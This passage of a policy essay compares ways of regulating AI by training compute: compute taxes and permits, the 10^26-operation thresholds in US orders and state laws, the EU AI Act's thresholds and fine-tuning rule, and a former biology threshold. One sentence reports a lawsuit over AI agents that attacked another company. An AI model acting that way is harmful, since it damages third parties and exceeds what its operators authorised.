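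Bornstein and Bedi claim that the scheme would benefit academics and smaller companies, who could earn money by being efficient. Their model doesn't show this, because it describes only one company and so can't compare small companies with large ones. Academics and companies too small to be covered would receive no permits to sell. Among covered companies, income would depend on size as well as efficiency. Suppose a company gets 20% more computation from its energy than the benchmark, and permits sell for the same price as the chip time they cover. If the company uses 10^25 FLOP a year, it earns $2.8 million from its spare permits. An equally efficient company using 10^27 FLOP, roughly what Bornstein and Bedi estimate OpenAI uses for inference, earns $280 million.

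Calero considers permit trading less suitable for AI than for carbon, because a FLOP used for frontier research may be much more dangerous than one used at a start-up. If a thousand small companies each sold a frontier developer permits for 10^24 FLOP, total computation would stay the same while the frontier developer gained 10^27 FLOP for research. The objection matters less for Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which aims to reduce electricity use and emissions, but it would be a serious problem for a field-wide cap on research.

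### Objections to taxing compute at all

Some critics think a compute tax is a bad idea whatever its form. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that governments should avoid taxing what businesses use to make other things. A compute tax raises costs in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which all use compute. The argument rests on a result economists call production efficiency, which implies that a government should let businesses produce as much as they can and tax what people finally buy. Albrecht adds that data centres are capital and can move. If a tax drives investment away, workers may bear much of the cost through lower wages.

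Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion for the near future. As AI replaces human labour, they would rely mainly on consumption taxes, possibly including a tax on the tokens that AI services sell to consumers. They would use compute taxes mainly in a later economy where autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and reinvest their earnings. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Even then they would exempt AI development, which Calero wants to tax.

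*The future of tax policy* (2026), a shorter article, compares taxing compute to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". It discloses that Korinek, one of its authors, holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

These arguments are strong against a tax meant to raise money, but much weaker against one meant to slow dangerous research. Korinek and Lockwood say they do not analyse taxes that steer behaviour or account for existential risk, and they list taxing harm to others as a standard lesson of public finance. Albrecht concedes that a compute tax would slow automation. He disagrees with someone like Calero about the harm itself, because he distrusts arguments that let people justify any policy by asserting that AI is wonderful or will kill everyone.

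Albrecht also doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute. A graphics chip can train a language model or render a video game. A narrow definition would encourage companies to relabel their work, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor, including laptops and phones. An allowance mostly solves the problem for ordinary users, since few laptop owners or game studios would come near $14 million of AI research a year. But it doesn't settle what counts as research inside the largest companies, and OpenAI's 73-cent rate in the example would give the company a strong reason to argue that its work isn't research.

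An allowance makes the revenue problem worse. Five companies, each with OpenAI's 2024 research budget, would together owe about $9 billion, or less than 0.2% of US federal revenue. Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center point out that the taxable amount would also shrink as training became more efficient. They cite a study in which even the most favourable AI scenario leaves federal debt near 126% of GDP in 2056, and they doubt that any of the proposed AI taxes would raise enough to change that outlook much. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

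Albrecht notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate. If an allowance exempted nine-tenths of the taxable compute, the government would need ten times the rate to raise the same revenue, and the total loss would be about ten times as large. Calero can accept both problems because revenue isn't his main aim.

An allowance also doesn't stop companies from leaving. Albrecht expects a US tax to push training to Canada or the Gulf states, and the think tank ITIF makes a similar argument in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), citing data centre investment in Brazil and Mexico. Taxing only the largest companies may make this worse, since they are best able to build elsewhere. Calero assumes either an international agreement or a time when the United States is far enough ahead of China to act alone. Without either, the objection seems right.

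ITIF also worries that higher costs would discourage smaller firms from adopting AI. An allowance protects small firms that do their own research, but many more small firms rent models from companies that would owe the tax. Those companies could try to pass the tax on to customers, but prices might not rise much because a tax on research, unlike a tax on tokens, doesn't make it more expensive to answer each additional request. The tax would probably affect small firms more by slowing improvement in the models they rent.

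## A single cut-off: 10^26 operations in US law

The taxes discussed so far are all proposals. American lawmakers have preferred a cut-off, and four of their rules set it at 10^26 operations: President Biden's since-revoked Executive Order 14110, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and later law SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. Some 2026 proposals would lower it to 10^25. The four rules differ mainly in what they require of a company that exceeds the cut-off, and in whether they require less of a small company.

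### The federal order

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Counting integer operations stopped developers from avoiding the rule by training with integer arithmetic. Companies had to tell the government how they protected a model's weights (its parameters) and how it performed in red-team tests, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour, such as help with making a biological weapon. The order didn't specify whether later fine-tuning counted towards the total. It set no second threshold based on cost or revenue, and no fines of its own.

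Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, so the two thresholds applied to roughly the same companies.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later order, Executive Order 14409, uses classified benchmarking to identify the frontier models it covers.

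### SB 1047

California's legislature passed a far more demanding rule in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, kept the 10^26 threshold but applied only if the compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 10^26 run costs $140 million and meets that condition. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost at $70 million, which would let a developer use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied.

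Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have been responsible for a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. That much compute costs about $42 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A small laboratory that fine-tuned a giant model on 1 GB of medical text could owe $2 million under the quadratic tax, but would have had no duties under SB 1047. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz stressed that the bill did not affect anyone below the two dollar thresholds, apart from some whistleblower protections and rules for people renting out very large clusters.

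But the bill could have affected small developers indirectly. It required a model's original developer to take reasonable care that modified copies didn't pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A company worried about this duty might have withheld its model's weights, and small laboratories that adapt open models would have had fewer to work with.

A covered developer had to be able to shut its models down completely, write and follow a safety protocol, and test for dangerous capabilities before release. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. The duties were mostly fixed, but the largest penalty rose linearly with compute. For the 10^26 run, it would have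 been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the veto. It dropped the cost test and added a test of the developer's revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Any company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

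A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. A large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, summarise its risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

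New York ended up with nearly the same rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original RAISE Act had a $100 million training-cost test like SB 1047's, and that the final version adopted California's coverage instead. Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

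The New York State Senate's amended text is stricter than California's in a few places. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a large developer's second violation can cost $3 million. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late. They also pay the regulator's running costs in "pro rata shares", though the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. Equal shares would burden the smallest of the large developers most, while shares based on compute would act like a small linear tax. The Act exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

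EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

| | Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Vetoed 2024 | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Second test | None | Compute cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for most duties | Same as SB 53 |
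| Later fine-tuning | Not specified | Separate line at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Added to the total | Added to the total |
| Time to report an incident | No such duty | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty on the 10^26 run | None of its own | $14 million, then $42 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both state laws add the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to that of the original run. They cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the run of exactly 10^26 in the examples would be covered after its first round of fine-tuning.

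A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A small developer that downloads a model above the threshold and trains it a little further doesn't qualify, even though the adapted model is still above the threshold. The same wording seems to leave a gap for models trained by more than one company. If one company trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company added another 5 × 10^25, the model would be above the threshold, but neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer.

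Both laws cover only foundation models, which must be general in their output and adaptable to many tasks, so narrow models are excluded whatever their size. SB 1047 had no such condition, so a weather model that cost enough to train would have needed a shutdown switch and an annual audit.

### What the jump costs

None of these rules places any obligation on the developers of the classifier, the 7-billion-parameter language model or the 10^25 run. These developers don't have to file a form to show they are exempt, whereas a tax with an allowance would probably require a return from anyone near the allowance. Ordinary law still applies to them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had attacked another company. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair-competition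 and nuisance laws, which apply regardless of how much compute a model took.

Above the cut-off, the burden depends on the cost of compliance. Suppose each developer trains one model a year, and the full set of duties in SB 53 costs a large developer $2 million a year in staff, lawyers and outside testing, while the shorter list costs a smaller developer $50,000. These assumed costs are well below the $14 million in the earlier comparison of shapes because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

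| Run | Developer's revenue | Chip bill | Compliance cost | Share of chip bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Any | $14 million | $0 | 0% |
| Just above 10^26 FLOP | Below $500 million | $140 million | $50,000 | 0.04% |
| Just above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million | $140 million | $2 million | 1.4% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Above $500 million | $1.4 billion | $2 million | 0.14% |

The large developer pays $20,000 per 10^24 FLOP for a model just above the line and $2,000 for one ten times the size. In practice the total cost probably rises somewhat with size, since a more capable model needs more testing. A company needs only one framework for all its models, which also favours the biggest developers. Even so, the regressive effect applies to companies that can spend $140 million on chips for a single run, and 1.4% is a small addition to that cost.

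The penalties also do not scale with the size of the run. A $1 million fine is 0.7% of the chip cost for the 10^26 run and 0.07% for a run ten times larger. SB 1047 would have set the largest penalty as a percentage, keeping it in proportion to the cost of the run.

### Stopping just short

How far below its preferred size would a developer go to avoid the compliance cost? The model from *AI Cap-and-Trade* gives a rough answer, since it implies that the last part of a company's preferred run is barely worth having. If x is the preferred run, L is the line, and a is the price of compute, then stopping at L costs the company

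(a·x/0.15) · [(x/L)^0.15 − 1] − a·(x − L)

where 0.15 is roughly the exponent at which removable loss falls with compute. The first term is the value of the lost performance, and the second is the money saved on chips.

With a preferred run of 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP, the first term is about $24.4 million and the second is $22.4 million, so stopping at 10^26 costs about $2 million, the same as complying. Large developers who wanted a run between 10^26 and 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP would do better to stop at 10^26, and those who wanted a larger one would go ahead and comply. If compliance cost $14 million, the range would extend to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. For a smaller developer with compliance costs of $50,000, it would end at about 1.025 × 10^26 FLOP.

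A developer who wanted to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP would give up about $220 million by stopping at the cut-off to save $2 million. The cut-off should therefore distort only a few decisions close to it, as long as the duties stay cheap. Heavier duties would widen the affected range, and so would a lower cut-off, because a fixed cost is larger relative to a smaller run.

French labour law provides good evidence that companies behave this way. Many of its rules, including a duty to set up a works council, started to apply when a firm reached 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found a bulge in the number of firms just below the threshold, and fewer than half as many firms with 50 employees as with 49. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax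 on labour, and that the total loss was 3.4% of GDP with France's rigid wages, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

Nobody seems to have found the same pattern among training runs. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the language model developer Cohere, warns that developers could game a compute threshold instead of reducing risk, but this is a prediction, and it would be hard to test. The French study could use records that count employees one by one, whereas Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be off by a factor of three. An error that large would hide a cluster of runs within 16% of the line. The reports that frontier developers publish under SB 53 won't help either, because they don't have to include training compute.

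### Revenue or a higher line?

A revenue test can relieve a small company of the expensive duties without relieving a large one that uses the same amount of compute. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue uses investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a company with $10 billion in revenue trains one of the same size. The revenue test frees only the start-up from the expensive duties, and the state still learns about the larger company's model. Raising the compute threshold to 3 × 10^26 would exempt both companies. SB 1047's cost test couldn't have separated them either, since their runs would cost the same at market prices.

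The revenue test will also matter more as chips get cheaper. If the price of compute keeps halving every 2.1 years, the chip cost of the 10^26 run will fall from $140 million to $14 million in about seven years. Many more companies could then afford to train models above the threshold, but those with less than $500 million in revenue would still have only the short list of duties. The cost test would instead have removed models from the law as chips got cheaper. In about a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and would no longer be covered, even if a giant company had trained it.

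A company can't avoid the revenue test by splitting into subsidiaries, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act add up the revenue of all companies under common control. The test does give companies a second threshold to stay below. A company with a 20% profit margin would lose $2 million in profit by turning away $10 million of business, so only companies within about 2% of the $500 million threshold would have any reason to limit their revenue.

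The revenue test is weak because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has few customers. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the largest model in the world, and California would require little more of it than publishing a web page and promising to report accidents. The legislature acknowledged some of this in SB 53's findings, which accept that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that another law may then be needed. Raising the compute figure instead would exempt every developer between the old line and the new one, whatever its resources. The revenue test is clearly better for protecting small companies, but it is worse for finding dangerous models than having no second test at all.

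### Is a cut-off good enough?

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 started an argument about compute thresholds in general. He questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly afterwards, replied that somebody has to decide which models to test for those risks. Without a threshold, it argued, every new model would need expensive tests for things like help with biological weapons, which could put many start-ups out of business. Counting users or measuring a model's effects on the world wouldn't help choose which models to test, because a regulator can do either only after release.

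Like Heim and Koessler, the article treats the threshold only as a first filter. It recommends setting the threshold just above the current generation of models and raising it for the next generation if tests find nothing dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law and AI, also favours a filter, because it spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. The paper recommends having some way to update the threshold.

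The institute's article also gives a reason to expect danger to arrive suddenly, which would suit a cut-off better than a smooth tax. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, though according to the article, getting the answer exactly right is often what matters. The jumps also came at different scales for different tasks and models. This supports testing models as they grow, but not any particular cut-off, and nobody has shown that a dangerous ability appears at 10^26 FLOP.

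Cohere objects that compute is too loosely connected to risk. Thresholds work well for low birth weight or for obstacles near airports, where the measured quantity is clearly related to the harm. In AI, better data, fine-tuning and new designs can all improve a model without much more compute. Cohere cites, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the point because it uses parameters instead of training compute. But Llama 3 8B took less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the 10^26 threshold, so a rule that applies only above that threshold would not cover models like it.

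In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues that a fixed threshold will cover more and more start-ups as computation gets cheaper. But if legislators raise the threshold to exempt them, he argues, they will miss small models that match the large ones of a year or two earlier. He says some 8-billion-parameter models matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release. He also thought OpenAI's o1 models, which improve when they have more time to reason about a question, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

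SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with part of the o1 problem by counting the computation used for reinforcement learning. They don't count the computation a model uses while answering, so a developer can still improve a model's results by increasing it without getting closer to the cut-off.

Ball's other worry is decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over several data centres. SB 1047 would have made cluster operators check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. A customer who rented a third of it from each of three operators might have avoided the checks. The developer's own duties would not have changed, since they depended on the total compute across all sites. Splitting a run therefore helps only a developer who is willing to break the law. According to Transformer, few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a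 model and then lie to the government about it. That is plausible for the companies now at the frontier, but less so for a foreign government or a criminal group.

Ball and Transformer disagree less than they seem to. Ball accepts that a compute threshold was a reasonable way to get the leading companies, about four of them, to talk to the federal government, but objects to using one for anything that imposes real costs on developers. Transformer doesn't want a company's permission to release a model to depend on compute alone. Ball's objection applies much more strongly to SB 1047, with its audits, shutdown requirement and percentage penalties, than to SB 53.

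The revenue test also resolves half of his dilemma, since California can leave the cut-off at 10^26 without burdening the start-ups that reach it. The test does not address capable models below the cut-off. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 2 × 10^25 next year, and even the richest company could then train an equally capable model without having to report to either state.

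## Cut-offs that depend on the kind of model: the EU AI Act and the US biology rule

The American cut-offs of 10^26 operations mostly apply regardless of what kind of work a model does. Two rules take the kind of work into account, in opposite ways. The EU AI Act starts at much lower amounts of compute but excludes narrow models, even those trained with a lot of compute. Executive Order 14110 had a second threshold, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins.

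### Two steps in the EU AI Act

The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, wherever the training took place. It defines a general-purpose model partly by whether the model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", which is hard to turn into a calculation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model therefore normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is a typical amount of compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

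The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were unrepresentative because they were research models from universities and non-profits.

The higher step is at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm.

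The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties at each step. Above 10^23, developers must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Above 10^25, developers must also notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft.

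Suppose the general-purpose duties cost $50,000 a year and the full set for a systemic-risk model costs $2 million, the same figures assumed for California's short and long lists. Suppose also that each developer trains one language model a year.

| Training compute | Chip bill | Compliance cost | Share of chip bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP (the 7-billion-parameter model) | $120,000 | Probably $0 | 0% |
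| Just above 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 | $50,000 | 36% |
| Just below 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $50,000 | 0.4% |
| Just above 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $2 million | 14% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | $2 million | 1.4% |

The share falls about a hundredfold between the two thresholds and then jumps again. The smallest developers the Act covers bear the heaviest relative burden, and they can be very small, since a start-up can afford $140,000 of chip time.

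Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public need not write the documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission interprets "free" strictly, so a licence doesn't qualify if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemption doesn't apply to models above 10^25 FLOP.

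The 7-billion-parameter run is only 16% below the lower threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer who reports 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP may have used 1.1 × 10^23. The threshold is also only indicative, and a model below it can "exceptionally" count as general-purpose if it is versatile enough. Since this model can write about anything, its developer can't be certain of being exempt.

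The method of counting is more favorable to small developers. Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, while compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts toward the higher threshold of 10^25. A developer who used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^24 for synthetic data would therefore exceed the higher threshold, but one who used a hundredth as much for each would stay below the lower one.

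The duties began in August 2025, but enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover. For one with €10 million, the maximum fine is one and a half times its turnover. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but the "whichever is higher" clause is hard to reconcile with a law otherwise designed to spare small firms.

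### Leaving the top category, or being put in it

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, this can mean notifying before training starts. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark scores or forecasts as evidence, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer with a 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP model has a better chance than one with a 10^26 FLOP model. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk rather than showing that there is none.

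The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides, and end only if it accepts the argument. A small company might have to pay for testing and security that turn out to be unnecessary. The Commission promises "particular consideration" for developers who had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, but the guidelines don't specify what that involves.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. This power covers efficiently trained frontier-level models, which the California and New York rules miss, but it leaves developers below the threshold less certain about whether their models will be designated.

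The 10^25 figure may change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review". Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### Which models are too narrow to count

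The European Commission illustrates its generality test with hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the lower threshold and costs about $1.4 million in chip time. Models that play chess or forecast the weather fail the test because they don't generate language or turn text into pictures. Models that transcribe speech, read text aloud, fill in damaged photographs or compose songs do generate suitable output, but the Commission would still exclude them if they do only that one task well. An ordinary image generator can count as general-purpose because people can ask it for almost any picture.

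For large narrow models, this exemption serves the same purpose as Sammet and Wale's γ, a separate tax rate for each type of data. It is also fairly hard to abuse, because the test depends on what the model can do, not on how the company markets it. A company that sold a chatbot as a legal assistant would still be covered by the rule if the chatbot could also write poems and computer code.

The output part of the test is easy to apply before training, but the range of tasks is much harder to judge, even afterwards. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media site. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or just "predicting the next token", and how general it seems depends on the description. They prefer to count the tasks that outside users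 can request, but admit that this isn't fully rigorous either. A speech model that transcribes, translates and summarises a hundred languages would be a difficult case. The Commission offers no list of tasks, though it says it may use benchmarks in future.

### Adapting someone else's model

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become responsible for the result as if it had built it. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company trains all N parameters on D_new tokens, and the original developer used D_old tokens, the ratio is

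6·N·D_new / (6·N·D_old) = D_new / D_old

The model's size cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule depends on whether the company used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission wanted this result because a fixed compute threshold would have allowed much less additional data for a large model than for a small one.

Take the small lab that adapts a model with 1 GB of medical text, or about 250 million tokens.

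| Model adapted | Compute used by the lab | One-third line | Cost of reaching the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | $330,000 |
| 175-billion-parameter model, trained on 300 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $150,000 |
| Model from the 10^26 run | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $46 million |

The lab would need 400 times as much text to reach the threshold for the 175-billion-parameter model and 24,000 times as much for the 10^26 FLOP model, so it has no duties under the Act as a model developer. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the threshold is close to SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

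If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the line is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For the model from the 10^26 run, this would cut the cost of reaching the line from $46 million to $4.6 million. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make the rule ten times stricter for its customers, although most small companies would spend far less than $4.6 million on fine-tuning.

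A company that exceeds the cut-off when modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model was a systemic-risk model, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The rule protects small developers well but works less well as a test of danger. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, and at about 14% in the largest general case they knew of in 2024. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A modification can therefore change a model a great deal while using far less than a third of the original compute. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, and nearly double the total without any of them crossing the threshold. The Commission admits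 that few modifications may qualify at present, and expects the number to grow as companies use more compute for them.

### The lower US threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations. According to Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, the reason was that such models could be used in bioterrorism. A model that can propose working proteins or genomes might help someone design a more harmful toxin or virus.

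The general threshold of 10^26 would have missed such models because they are much smaller than the leading chatbots. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covers nearly a hundred of them. One, the 2023 protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is six times the biology threshold but less than 1% of the general one. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3 took more in 2024, about 10^24 FLOP. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula.

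These are all broad models of biological sequences. More specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, predict particular properties of a protein. Epoch AI finds that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised ones. So even within biology, the threshold was more likely to cover general models than specialised ones.

The US biology rule could also apply to fairly small developers. If a report cost $50,000, that would be 36% of the chip bill for a biology model just above 10^23 operations, and about 6% for one the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B. For a general model just above 10^26 operations, it would be 0.04%.

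The order didn't define "primarily". If it meant more than half, a company could have avoided reporting by mixing in slightly more ordinary text than biological data. For a run like xTrimoPGLM-100B's, this would have doubled the compute and added about $830,000 to the cost of chips, so reporting would have been much cheaper. The more important gap was that a company could train a chatbot on large amounts of biological data without having to report it until the training compute reached 10^26 operations.

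The biology threshold ended when President Trump revoked the order, and the California and New York laws didn't bring it back. Federal policy has shifted its focus to companies that make DNA to order. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes a plan to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the requested sequences and verify their customers. The revoked order had a similar funding condition, which the later Executive Order 14292 renews.

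Screening costs model developers nothing and doesn't depend on how much compute went into a design. It can also stop a dangerous order based on advice from a chatbot that the biology threshold would not have covered. But it works only if the supplier recognises the sequence as dangerous, and a condition on federal funding doesn't bind buyers who receive none.

### The same compute, treated in opposite ways

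The EU's lower threshold and the US biology threshold are both 10^23, but they apply to almost entirely different models. In the table, "above" means slightly more compute than the figure given.

| Model | Training compute | EU rules for models | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer classifier | 2 × 10^15 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
| Weather model | 10^24 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
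| Protein model like xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Probably no duties | Reporting |
| Language model | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | General-purpose duties | No duties |
| Language model | Above 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties as well | No duties |
| Language model | Above 10^26 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties as well | Reporting |

The protein model is probably outside the EU rules because it generates chains of amino acids, which are not what the Commission means by language. The Commission couldn't designate it as a systemic risk either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

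The EU's approach assumes that a model with fewer uses is less dangerous. This is reasonable for chess or weather, where even a very good model can't do much harm. A narrow model can be misused in fewer ways, but one of those ways may still be very harmful. For example, a model that can only design viruses could be more dangerous than a chatbot trained with ten times as much compute.

The American rule had a practical advantage because a developer knows what data it will use before training starts, but may not know how general the finished model will be. However, a regulator has to list the dangerous fields in advance. A good rule could combine the two approaches by exempting narrow models and setting lower thresholds for a few named fields. That would add duties for some university spin-offs and biotech companies, but not for developers of medical imaging or weather forecasting models.

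### Do specialised systems have the heavier burden?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the Act restricts some specialised AI more than general AI, which they compare to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye. They blame lobbying by companies with large models. The Act exempts narrow models only from its rules for models. Specialised AI can still fall under a separate part of the Act, which regulates AI systems, the finished products that people use. Compute plays no role in deciding which systems are high-risk.

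According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for errors and bias, and test the system before selling it.

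El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right that some specialised systems have the heavier burden. The skin-cancer classifier is exempt as a research project, but if a company sold it to clinics, it would probably be high-risk, because EU law generally requires an outside body to assess diagnostic software. The company would then have extensive duties for a model that cost less than a cent to train. The developer of the 7-billion-parameter language model would probably have none, and the developer of a language model trained with ten times the compute would mainly have paperwork.

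That burden is easier to defend than their analogy suggests. A missed melanoma does the same harm however little compute the classifier used. The same high-risk rules would apply to a skin-cancer product that another company built on a general language model, just as a general practitioner who starts performing eye surgery has to meet the standards for eye surgeons.

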